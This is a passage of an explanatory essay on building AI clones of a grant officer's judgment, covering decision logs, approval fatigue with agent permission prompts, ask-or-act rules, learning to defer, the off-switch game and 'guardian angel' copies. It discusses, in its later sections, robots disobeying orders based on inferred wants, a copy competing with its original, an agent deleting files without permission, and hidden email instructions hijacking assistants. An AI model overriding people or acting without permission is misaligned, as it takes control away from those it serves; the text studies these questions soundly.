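To find out which inputs the expert uses, de Haan and colleagues train one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs. Six input columns give 2⁶ = 64 subsets. They then ask the expert about the cases on which the policies for different subsets disagree most, or run the policies and see which earns the highest reward. Their method took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needs the expert's answers on the cases the copy reaches.

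Current systems still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot control, lists cars that stay stopped because they were stopped a moment ago and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle. So far, each case has needed either its own fix or burdensome queries to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. For one component of its own system, the paper concludes that copying the input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data would not help. In a grant log, a time stamp on every entry would at least make it easy to remove whatever the foundation added after the decision, but it would not help remove the column for last year's decision, which was already there.

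### A click or a considered answer

An approval looks the same in the log whether the officer thought about it for a second or an hour. Anthropic has published relevant figures from Claude Code, its programming agent, which asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

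Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so careful users might also approve 97%. Anthropic tested how carefully people check by having 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replacing one of the prompts with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. A classifier that the company was about to make the default approver judged the same commands.

| Who decided | Dangerous commands stopped |
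|---|---|
| Testers, overall | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| The classifier | 89% |

Anthropic was arguing for the classifier, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. But even early in a session, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

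A clone trained on these approvals would estimate an 86% chance of approval for a dangerous command, and if it always chose the likelier decision, it would approve every one. It would still look accurate, because it would match the testers on 86% of the dangerous commands and ordinary users on 97% of their prompts.

Preference inference would go wrong in a stranger way. In the noisy-choice formula, approval rates translate into the following values of βΔ, the strength of the preference multiplied by how carefully the person chooses:

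| Type of decision | Approved | βΔ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permission prompt | 97% | 3.5 |
| Dangerous command | 86% | 1.8 |
| Plan | 61% | 0.4 |

A system that assumed people took equal care with every decision would infer that they want dangerous commands more than the average plan. The more sensible explanation is that they read plans and barely look at prompts. To infer this, the system needs a record of which form each decision took and a model of the chooser that lets β differ between forms.

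The log also misses many decisions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Like the assistant's screening, this keeps cases out of the log, but here the users themselves remove them.

The classifier did better than the testers because it applies written criteria, such as whether an action is irreversible, instead of imitating anyone's clicks. It still sometimes misjudges what the user has consented to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but counted something the user had said or approved earlier as permission, although the post notes that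 one approval doesn't establish a pattern.

When the officer handles forty requests in an afternoon, some of her clicks may be of this kind. If the log recorded how long she spent on each request and where it came in the sitting, a system could give hurried approvals less weight. The foundation could also change the form, for example by having her enter an amount and a one-line reason instead of pressing a button. This would probably change some of her decisions as well as the record of them.

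### When people know that a model is learning from them

People may decide differently if they know their choices will train a model. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found this in five studies of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject unfair ones.

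An earlier paper, Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), describes the procedure. In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half learned beforehand that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and they saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the others did, but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike. In a second experiment, people training an AI also rejected more offers when only strangers would face it.

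The participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. It's unclear whether an officer would turn down real projects to influence what a system learns. But the participants didn't become stricter as a calculated way to earn more later. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants would have earned more both immediately and in the future by accepting unfair offers, and they still tended to reject them.

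Participants in the 2024 studies were also invited back and told that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. Decisions made after the recording ends may therefore be a poor baseline for how someone would decide unobserved.

In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most people agreed to let their answers train an AI, and most didn't read the explanation of how it would use them. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who had been told nothing about training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. The length of the explanation made little difference. Because people chose whether to read it, some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't. Either way, a dataset collected with consent will mix two patterns of behavior.

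For the officer, the change might not be bad. If she knows that a system will repeat her decisions thousands of times, she may stop favoring her home town and read newcomers' requests more carefully. Her log would then predict her ordinary decisions less well but come closer to her endorsed judgment. Or she might act stricter for show than she would want anyone to be. To tell which happened, the foundation would at least have to record when she learned about the training.

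Some people might prefer to leave less of a record. In a survey in the working paper *Labor as Capital*, employees who had received information about AI said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to withhold documentation of their work. These are stated intentions, which may differ from what people would do at their jobs. If they did follow through, the missing entries would probably be the ones that contain the most expertise.

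### Suggestions the person saw first

When someone sees a suggestion before making a decision, the decision partly reflects the suggestion. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this effect in pathologists, who first gave their own estimate and then revised it after seeing an AI's. On a scale where 0 means keeping the original estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average was 0.51. If the officer would have scored a project 4 but shifted by that much toward an AI's score of 8, the log would record about 6 as her judgment. The pathologists seemed to shift more toward the AI's estimate under time pressure.

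Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied how a language model's suggestions affect the labels people produce for training and testing models. They had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy and housing affordability. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people saw no suggestions. Others saw the model's suggested labels in a list, in a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

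People followed the language model's suggested labels often enough to change which themes the data contained. When the researchers graded the model against the assisted labels, its score rose significantly, even though the model had not improved. Several labels were often defensible for the same excerpt, and the suggestions moved people toward the model's choice.

The usual signs of care would not have revealed this. People with suggestions took no less time than people without them, reported more confidence in their answers, and passed simple comprehension checks about as often.

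The same could happen with the officer's clone. Suppose it agrees with her on 72 of 100 requests when she decides alone. If she sees its recommendation first and accepts it on half of the other 28, the log will show 86% agreement. The foundation might conclude that the clone is ready for more responsibility. If it retrains the clone on these decisions, the clone will learn its own earlier mistakes from 14 of every 100 new rows. Working with the clone may also gradually change how she judges requests, as happened with the biased network in the face experiment, but these rows would be misleading even if her judgment stayed the same.

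The officer could enter her decision before the recommendation appears, and the log could keep both that decision and her final one. The foundation could also hide the recommendation on a random share of requests. Only the decisions she made before or without seeing the recommendation would count toward the agreement score. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues showing that hiding it at random also makes it possible to compare her decisions with and without AI help, even though the outcomes of declined requests are missing. The same data give only a range for how well the AI would do by itself.

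### What a usable log holds

For the brass band, the original log would contain $8,000, no earlier grants, and "declined". This is what a fuller entry might look like:

| Field | Entry for the brass band |
|---|---|
| How it reached her | Forwarded by lottery; odds for this type were 1 in 10 |
| What she had in front of her | Application form, cover letter, notes from a telephone call |
| Options she considered | $8,000 to buy instruments, $3,000 to rent them, nothing |
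| Suggestion | The clone recommended declining; she saw this after her first decision |
| First and final decision | $3,000 for one year, both times |
| Reason | Renting lets the children start without buying everything |
| Circumstances | First of three requests that morning, 25 minutes |
| Rules and budget | Current guidelines, 60% of the year's money left |
| Use of the record | She knew that it would train a model |
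| Outcome | Report due in a year |

The log also needs a row for each of the 600 requests she never saw, with the reason the assistant stopped it. Without these rows, nobody can calculate the weights or notice that individuals are missing altogether.

Medical researchers have drawn up similar requirements for health data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that the documentation say who decided on the labels and how they were produced. The documentation should also identify labels with a high risk of bias, such as those that depend on one person's discretion, as every label in the officer's log does.

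Software can fill in most of these fields, but the officer has to write the options and the reason herself. At 30 seconds per request, this would take her a little over three hours a year for 400 requests. If that is too much, she could write them only for requests above a certain amount and for a random sample of the rest. A reason written in 30 seconds may be a rationalization, but the foundation can check it against her other decisions.

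When the officer makes a decision, the foundation has to record what she saw on her screen and what she would have decided without the clone's recommendation, because it can't reliably reconstruct either later. It can add some other information afterwards, such as how a project turned out or which guidelines applied in March.

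## When should the system ask instead of imitating?

Suppose a clone of the officer is about to decline a request, and there is a 5% chance that declining is wrong. The clone could decline anyway or ask her. Her answer would probably be better, but if the clone asks her about everything, it saves her no work.

### The ask-or-act rule

Let p be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, and q the chance that the person's own answer is wrong. L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the cost of asking, in the same units. A system that acts can expect to lose pL. A system that asks and follows the answer can expect to lose qL + c. It should therefore ask when

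(p − q) × L > c

Here is the rule for p = 5%, q = 0 and c = 2:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Expected loss if it acts | Cost if it asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | Act |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | Ask |

Asking breaks even at a loss of 40. If the officer would get 4% of such requests wrong herself, asking would save only 1 even at a loss of 100, so the system should act without asking.

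Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold, such as 90%. With q = 0, the rule also gives a threshold, but it depends on the loss L. The system should ask if p is above c/L, which is 10% for a loss of 20 and 2% for a loss of 100.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version that also covers questions that only partly settle the matter. The value of information is the expected improvement in decisions from learning something:

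value of a question = expected utility of the best decision after the answer − expected utility of the best decision now

The system asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts if no question is worth its cost.

For example, suppose the system thinks there is a 30% chance that the officer would want to fund the brass band, and a wrong decision means a loss of 20. Declining has an expected loss of 6. Asking her to decide would remove that loss, for a net gain of 4 after subtracting 2 for asking. The system could instead ask a quicker question, such as whether she wants more music projects this year. Suppose there is a 40% chance she says yes. A yes would raise the chance that she wants to fund the band to 60%, and a no would lower it to 10%. The quick question would then reduce the expected loss to 4.4, a gain of 1.6, so the system should ask her to decide unless that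 takes much more of her time than the quick question. If a yes would raise the chance only to 45%, the system would decline whatever she said, and the quick question would be worthless.

Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate the probabilities, generate the possible answers to each question it could ask, and re-estimate the probabilities given each answer. They tested this on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In one test, naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10, so a good method had to ask more questions when the stakes were higher. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each condition. Someone still has to assign values to the losses and to the user's time.

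### Answers that the system can use again

If n future decisions depend on the same answer, the condition becomes n(p − q)L > c. At a loss of 20, asking the question in the table saves only 1 per decision, but the total saving exceeds c after three decisions.

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies when a web agent should ask questions as it books travel, shops and schedules meetings for the same user. In the paper's example, knowing which seat the user prefers improves each flight booking by 0.05, and asking carries a penalty of 0.15. An agent that considers each booking separately would lose 0.10 by asking, so it never asks, however often the user flies. Over four flights, the answer adds 0.20, which leaves a net gain of 0.05 after the penalty.

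Their method, Active Preference Acquisition, works as follows:

1. A language model estimates how often the user will need each type of task.
2. The system tries out sample tasks to see how much knowing a missing preference would improve its choices.
3. It multiplies the two and subtracts the cost of asking, including a charge for revealing private information.
4. It asks the questions with the highest net value for their cost, within a limit per interaction, and recalculates after each answer.

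Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated users with 27 attributes each, about half of them hidden at the start. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth asking about paid off only through reuse. An agent that valued only the current task acquired 5.1% of these, and the new method acquired 80.3%. But acquiring preferences is only useful if the benefit exceeds the cost. These are the results over 10 tasks:

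| Policy | Questions | Utility before costs | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Ask what a language model considers most important | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Value the current task only | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ideal policy that knows the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

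Asking everything was worse than asking nothing. Letting a language model choose the questions didn't work either, partly because it asked about details that never mattered, such as a favorite color. The new method had a small lead over valuing only the current task, and at 10 tasks that lead could be due to chance. The lead was clearer at 20 tasks among users with preferences that were worth learning only if they were reused. The new method acquired 80.3% of those preferences, which is probably too many, since the ideal policy acquired only 44.9%. Forecasting each user's future tasks made no measurable difference compared with assuming every type was equally common. The users were also simulated, and they answered exactly and never got annoyed.

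Asking the grant officer whether she treats towns and villages alike could be worth half an hour of her time, because her answer would affect 80 borderline requests a year. A careless answer would also affect all 80, since the system would reuse it.

Another way to choose questions is to pick those that best identify the person. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, an untested proposal, would train a language model on large sets of personality tests. A program would search the answers for the sequence of questions that most quickly reveals which respondent is answering, and the model would learn to interview new people in the same way. This could produce good general profiles, but a question can reveal a lot about the officer without changing any grant decision, and such a question has no value under the rule above.

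### Estimating the chance of error

The simplest way to estimate p is from the clone's own probabilities. If the clone assigns a 95% probability to the officer declining, its estimated chance of error in predicting a decline is 5%. This estimate is correct if the clone is calibrated, meaning that the officer makes 95% of the decisions to which the clone assigns a probability of 95%.

Language models can also state their confidence in words. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence was not consistently better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. The paper also shows that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the task as a whole. As with cloning, it matters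 whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in a few tasks.

A developer can train several clones on different samples of the log and compare their predictions. The clones will tend to agree on common types of request and disagree on rare ones. This helps to separate ignorance from noise. If every clone gives a newcomer a 30% chance of approval, more data won't change that estimate much, because the officer's decisions vary or depend on something the log leaves out. If the estimates range from 5% to 80%, a few answers from her could resolve the disagreement.

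**Conformal prediction.** This method turns a model's probabilities into a short list of options that includes the right one with a chosen frequency. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which. KnowNo works like this:

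1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The researchers have already done this for several hundred situations in which they know the right answer. From the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers, they calculate a threshold.
4. The robot keeps every option above the threshold. If only one is left, it acts. If there are several, it asks the person to choose.

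For the officer, with 99 test requests and a target of 90%, the threshold would be the tenth-lowest probability that the clone gave to her actual decisions. If that threshold is 35%, the clone acts when it gives approval a probability of 80%, because declining has only 20%. It asks her when it gives approval 60%, because declining then has 40%, which is also above the threshold.

When a robot sorted food according to someone's partly stated preferences, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of the steps. A simpler method with the same rate of correct plans asked at 72%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks with KnowNo and 38% without any help. KnowNo's guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks more often. GPT-3.5, an older language model, was biased toward options D and E but still reached the target by asking in 86% of cases.

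The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same mix as the test situations and people answer truthfully and correctly. Even then, it holds only on average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that easy cases may do better than the target while hard ones do worse, and that an exact guarantee for each case is impossible without strong assumptions. A single target is also the same whatever the stakes, so the foundation would need a stricter one for large grants.

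**Learning to defer** trains two models together, a classifier that decides cases and a rejector that passes some of them to a human expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) shows how to train both from samples of the expert's decisions. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the loss for passing on a case can include a penalty if the expert is wrong and a fixed penalty for consulting them. These correspond to qL and c in the ask-or-act rule. The rejector can learn where the expert is better than the classifier, not just where the classifier is unsure. But to learn when the expert is wrong, it needs correct answers from a source other than the expert.

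**Acting only where plausible models agree.** Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built disagreement into the imitator. It keeps a list of possible models of the person, weighted by how well they fit the decisions so far, and drops the least plausible. For each option it takes the lowest probability that any remaining model gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks with the leftover probability:

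| | Approve | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In this example, the imitator approves with probability 0.2, declines with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.5. If all three models gave approval a probability of 0.7, it would never ask. It would approve 70% of such requests at random, as the officer appears to do.

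Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions become rare over time, and that events that would be unlikely if the person made every decision stay unlikely under the imitator. Unlike the guarantees for DAgger, these guarantees don't require the imitator to restart repeatedly in identical circumstances, but they do require the person's true policy to be among the models at the start. In a toy example, an imitator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if their recommendations clearly stop fitting their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models. In 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client left.

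The timing of questions also matters. Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and others in which the system starts asking questions when the estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until it falls below a lower one. The system asks more questions overall but interrupts less often, which an officer might prefer.

### Deferring and obeying

The rule assumes that the system tries to reduce the person's losses. Assistance games make this assumption explicit. The human and the machine share a payoff, but the machine is uncertain what it is and has to learn about it from the human.

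*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that can carry out an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. A rational human allows it only if U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That is at least as much as the robot would get by acting without waiting or by switching itself off.

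Suppose a system estimates that a payment has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the officer and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Paying immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the system proposes the payment first and she blocks it when it would be worth −20, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The difference of 4 is the value of the information in her answer. If the system put the chance of the payment being worth 10 at 100%, it would expect to gain nothing by asking.

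The case for waiting is weaker when the human makes mistakes. If the officer gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is less than 4 when e is above one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

The argument also assumes that waiting is free and that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the second assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

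| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and blocking it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and waits only with code for 2.0. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and average 2. So a question to the officer should include what the system has found out, such as the price of renting instruments. But Garber and colleagues prove that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the best assistant defer less.

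Larger assistance games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a standard reinforcement learning method failed at one. The paper's system learns to predict the hidden reward and the person's actions, and uses these predictions to plan.

The system may have reason to think the answer it gets is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the human wants and acts on that. It proves that an ideal robot of the second kind does better if the human sometimes errs. The more errors the human makes, the more this robot can eventually gain over the obedient one, but the longer it takes to learn.

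The result depends on the robot's model of the human. In simulations, a robot whose model included irrelevant features of the options still did better than an obedient one. When the model left out features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. If the officer approves a request because of its cover letter, a system that can't take cover letters into account may mistake a good decision for a lapse. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey the first several orders while checking whether they fit the model. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should go on obeying.

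### When the clone is confident and the log is wrong

Under the ask-or-act rule, a decision is wrong if the officer would not stand by it. The methods above mostly estimate instead the chance that the clone's decision differs from the one she would have logged.

Suppose the log contains 50 requests for about $8,000 from newcomers, and she declined 49 of them on hurried afternoons. The clone estimates a 2% chance of error. If an error means a loss of 100, asking her about the next such request would avoid an expected loss of 2. Asking also means a loss of 2, so the clone declines the request without asking. But if she would fund half of these applicants after a quiet morning and a phone call, the real chance of error is 50%, and asking would avoid an expected loss of 50.

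More elaborate methods don't solve this problem. Several clones trained on the same refusals will agree. Conformal prediction sets its threshold using decisions she made in the same hurry. A rejector trained on the log won't pass these requests on, because the classifier already matches her decisions. Cohen and colleagues' imitator will stop asking about them, which is correct if the aim is to act as she does. In an assistance game, a system that treats the refusals as deliberate will become certain that she doesn't want to fund newcomers.

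Groups of experts can be consistently wrong too, as the corn judges were. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that the data alone can't rule this out unless we assume the experts are pursuing one narrow, recorded outcome. The paper proposes comparing decisions across demographic groups to look for signs of shared error, though such signs aren't proof.

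One remedy is to ask about some cases in which the clone is confident. Each year the foundation could pick 20 of the clone's most confident refusals at random and have the officer review them without time pressure. If she reversed six, the error rate for such refusals would be about 30%. If she reversed none, it could still be as high as 14%. At 2 per question, the reviews would cost 40, less than the loss of 100 from one mistake. Careful review costs more than an ordinary question, but the foundation would also learn how far to trust the clone on other requests.

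### Four more reasons to ask

**Unfamiliar cases.** A clone can give a confident answer about a type of request that rarely appears in the log. A rough check is to count similar past cases, though deciding which cases are similar is harder than the calculation. If all n of them went the same way, and every approval rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next one goes the other way is 1/(n + 2). At a loss of 20, asking is better when that chance is above 10%, so the system needs at least 8 matching decisions before it acts alone. At a loss of 100, it needs 48. For requests from individuals, which the assistant never forwarded, n is 0 and the chance is 50%.

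**Irreversible acts.** Suppose a wrong refusal does 100 units of harm once the applicant has received it, but only 5 if the officer catches it first. If the clone holds its refusals for a week and she reliably reviews them, a 5% error rate causes an average of 0.25 units of harm per request instead of 5, though she also spends time reviewing. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an agent four choices: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting includes preparing a draft that the person can reject. They also argue that an agent must verify that it has permission to act instead of inferring it from behavior. If the officer has approved forty grants in a row, the system has evidence of what she likes, but it still needs permission to pay the forty-first.

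**Old evidence.** If 10% of the officer's rules of thumb change each year, one she stated two years ago has a 19% chance of being out of date. Asking again becomes worthwhile after about a year for a decision with a loss of 20, and after about ten weeks for one with a loss of 100. If she has left the foundation, the system can't ask her again. Standard methods don't account for changes in an expert's judgment. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, lists changes in the expert's behavior among the things its analysis doesn't cover.

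**Conflict between the log and a stated rule.** The foundation's guidelines may require the officer to ignore applicants' earlier grants, while her log shows that she approves newcomers much less often. The log may be biased or the rule out of date. If the system considers both equally likely, it has a 50% chance of error on every request where the two disagree, and one answer from her could settle dozens of these requests. FABLE, the system that Jin and colleagues built, treats the preferences users state at the start as evidence that later feedback can overrule. That seems reasonable for a preference about the length of an answer, but it would be a mistake for a rule against discrimination, because the system would learn to break the rule from a person who keeps breaking it.

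### How reliable are the answers?

In the table at the start, the officer's answer is assumed to be always right. Earlier, though, she gave her usual decision only 90% of the time. If her usual decision is the right one and she answers the system's questions with the same care, her answers will be wrong 10% of the time (q = 10%). In that case, a clone with a 5% chance of error shouldn't ask her, because her answer is more likely to be wrong than its own. Asking helps if the question makes her think harder than usual, or if she has information that the clone lacks.

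The value of q also depends on how many questions she gets and which ones. People may stop reading, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done after dozens of permission prompts. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that standard learning-to-defer methods may send people disproportionately many cases of a type that is rare in the data. In the paper's experiments, this skewed mix led people to make worse decisions, probably because it differed from what they expected, according to exploratory analyses. If the clone sent the officer mostly requests that deserve a refusal, she might approve a few because so many refusals in a row felt wrong. Telling her how the system chose the requests could help.

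Sometimes a person may have no settled preference for a question to uncover. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many chose the first but set a higher price on the second. People seem to pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when pricing, so they form a preference partly in response to the question. Similarly, the officer might pick the brass band over a sports festival if she can fund only one, but offer the festival more money when asked how much each deserves.

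People can also fail to notice that an answer isn't theirs. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Many who missed a switch gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made, sometimes naming features that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later study, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's answers to two questions in a survey on moral issues, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. False feedback of this kind can shift people's later attitudes.

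A system might mistakenly store "prefers not to fund newcomers" and later ask the officer to confirm it. Her agreement would be weak evidence, even though she would probably notice if someone reversed a decision she had spent 25 minutes on, and she might even come to hold the view. It would be safer to ask her to choose between two real requests before showing her the stored preference.

Repeating a question can also make the answer more reliable. Suppose one answer will decide 40 requests, each wrong decision loses 20, and the clone's current rule has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the officer's answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, following it increases the expected loss by 40, before counting the loss from asking. If the system asks three times, weeks apart and in different words, and takes the majority, the chance of error falls to 2.8%, as long as her mistakes are independent. Following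 the majority then reduces the expected loss by 17.6, while asking three times adds 6. If she makes the same mistake every time, repeating the question doesn't improve the answer.

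## Would a faithful copy of someone's judgment be fit to act for them?

Suppose the foundation has improved its log, the clone has asked its questions, and the clone now predicts the officer's decisions as well as anyone could. The foundation could then give it access to her account and budget, but a high prediction score doesn't show whether the clone would act in her interest, whether she has authorized it to act, or whether her own judgment is good enough for the task.

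### Guardian angels

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen (2026) argues for delegating a great deal to such copies. He proposes language models that each emulate one user's personality, values and preferences, instead of one assistant with the same character for everyone. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another person (the principal) has aims of their own. Branwen says his proposal "weakly solves" this problem by making the agent as much like the principal as possible. Jeremy Allaire's double mostly answers his employees' questions, but a guardian angel would do the work itself or supervise other AI agents, while the person decides what is worth doing.

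The model would learn in four ways:

1. It trains on everything the person has written or recorded, such as emails, notes and chat logs.
2. It keeps training as new text arrives, so that a correction changes the model permanently. Mixing in a little old data keeps it from forgetting what it knew.
3. It asks the person about matters on which several versions of the model disagree.
4. It trains on the answers.

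Branwen emphasizes asking the person questions because everyday life is repetitive. Even a complete record of someone's days gives little evidence of how they would choose in an unusual situation, and a short questionnaire may give more. He expects the system to ask many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day. In his view, a system that never asks is unaligned, uncalibrated or incompetent.

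Branwen also hopes that these models will resist manipulation. An assistant built to serve anyone may obey an instruction hidden in an email because some user might want that, but a model of one person should be harder to trick into sending her passwords to a stranger, since she would not want it to. He calls this speculation, and a reader of the proposal replied that attackers would adapt, for instance by posing as a new source of information about the person's preferences.

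There is little evidence yet. In the summer of 2026 Branwen was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own text, including over a million chat messages. He wants to type in one sentence and get an essay he could publish. He has founded a company to pursue the idea but reports no results so far. Guardian angels would only have to keep the model's values from drifting much within one human lifetime, and he doesn't claim they would solve AI alignment in general.

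### Is a copy an ally?

Branwen writes that a guardian angel is "by definition, allied with its principal". One critic answered that a copy might treat the original as a rival, because some of a person's preferences are about themselves.

Suppose the officer wants children to learn music and also wants to be promoted. If training copies the second wish literally, the clone will want to be promoted itself. It would agree with her about who should get a violin but compete with her for the promotion. Let U(w, i) be how good the situation w is when i is the one who counts as "me". The officer cares about U(w, officer) and the literal copy about U(w, copy). Her log is consistent with either goal, since she was the only "me" when she made those decisions. A clone could therefore predict all of them correctly and still put its own interests ahead of hers.

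But a developer doesn't have to copy the wish in this way. A model that predicts the officer's next email can treat the word "I" in it as referring to her. A separate system could then use the model's predictions to serve her, as in an assistance game. The critic accepted emulating a user's values and objected only to emulating their personality and output as well. So a guardian angel could be an ally because of how its developers set its goals, rather than because it resembles her.

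### "With higher quality"

The copy is also supposed to produce what the person would, "but with higher quality". The same critic thought that this phrase hides nearly all of the alignment problem, because anyone who could make an emulated person smarter without corrupting their values would already have solved most of that problem. Christiano's argument about goal inference leads to the same difficulty, since improving on a person requires a model of their mistakes.

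Branwen's best reply is that much of the improvement comes from effort. A model can brainstorm, criticize and rewrite for longer than a person has patience for, and the person can judge the result. Suppose the clone drafts 20 letters to the brass band, predicts how much the officer would like each one, and picks the best. If its errors vary as much as the quality of the letters does, and both follow a bell curve, the results are:

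| Number of drafts | Improvement the clone predicts | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The improvements are in standard deviations above an average draft. More effort does help, but only half as much as the clone predicts, because the clone tends to pick letters it has overrated.

The officer can catch an overrated letter by reading it, but she would find it much harder to tell whether a five-year funding plan is better than the one she would have written. To write a better plan, the clone has to work out what she would think if she knew more, and her approval is weak evidence that it has succeeded.

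### Which wishes should it follow?

Another reader asked what a guardian angel should do for someone addicted to online sports betting. It could find her better odds or help her stop, and both would serve something she wants. Someone in a troubled marriage may want help committing to it in March and help leaving in June. An accurate copy would contain both wishes but could act on only one. If it did whatever the person was most likely to do that evening, the gambler would continue to bet.

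For most such doubts, Branwen suggests asking the principal. Here the gambler's answer depends on when the system asks, so it would be better to ask about the conflict in advance. The gambler could set a limit of $50 a month and require a week's delay before any increase, so that one evening's temptation wouldn't raise the limit. It would rise only if the gambler still wanted the increase a week later.

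This doesn't help with the marriage, because each wish may last for months. A model that talks to the person every day may also affect which wish she acts on. Branwen's principles forbid guiding the principal in any way that doesn't derive from the principal. But encouragement to stay and encouragement to leave would both derive from her.

### Prediction and permission

A third reader imagined an agent that deletes a project from someone's computer because it predicts that the owner will never finish the project and would want the storage space. Even if both predictions are right, the owner has good reason to be angry. She might like having the project without planning to finish it. She could also have changed her mind until the files were gone.

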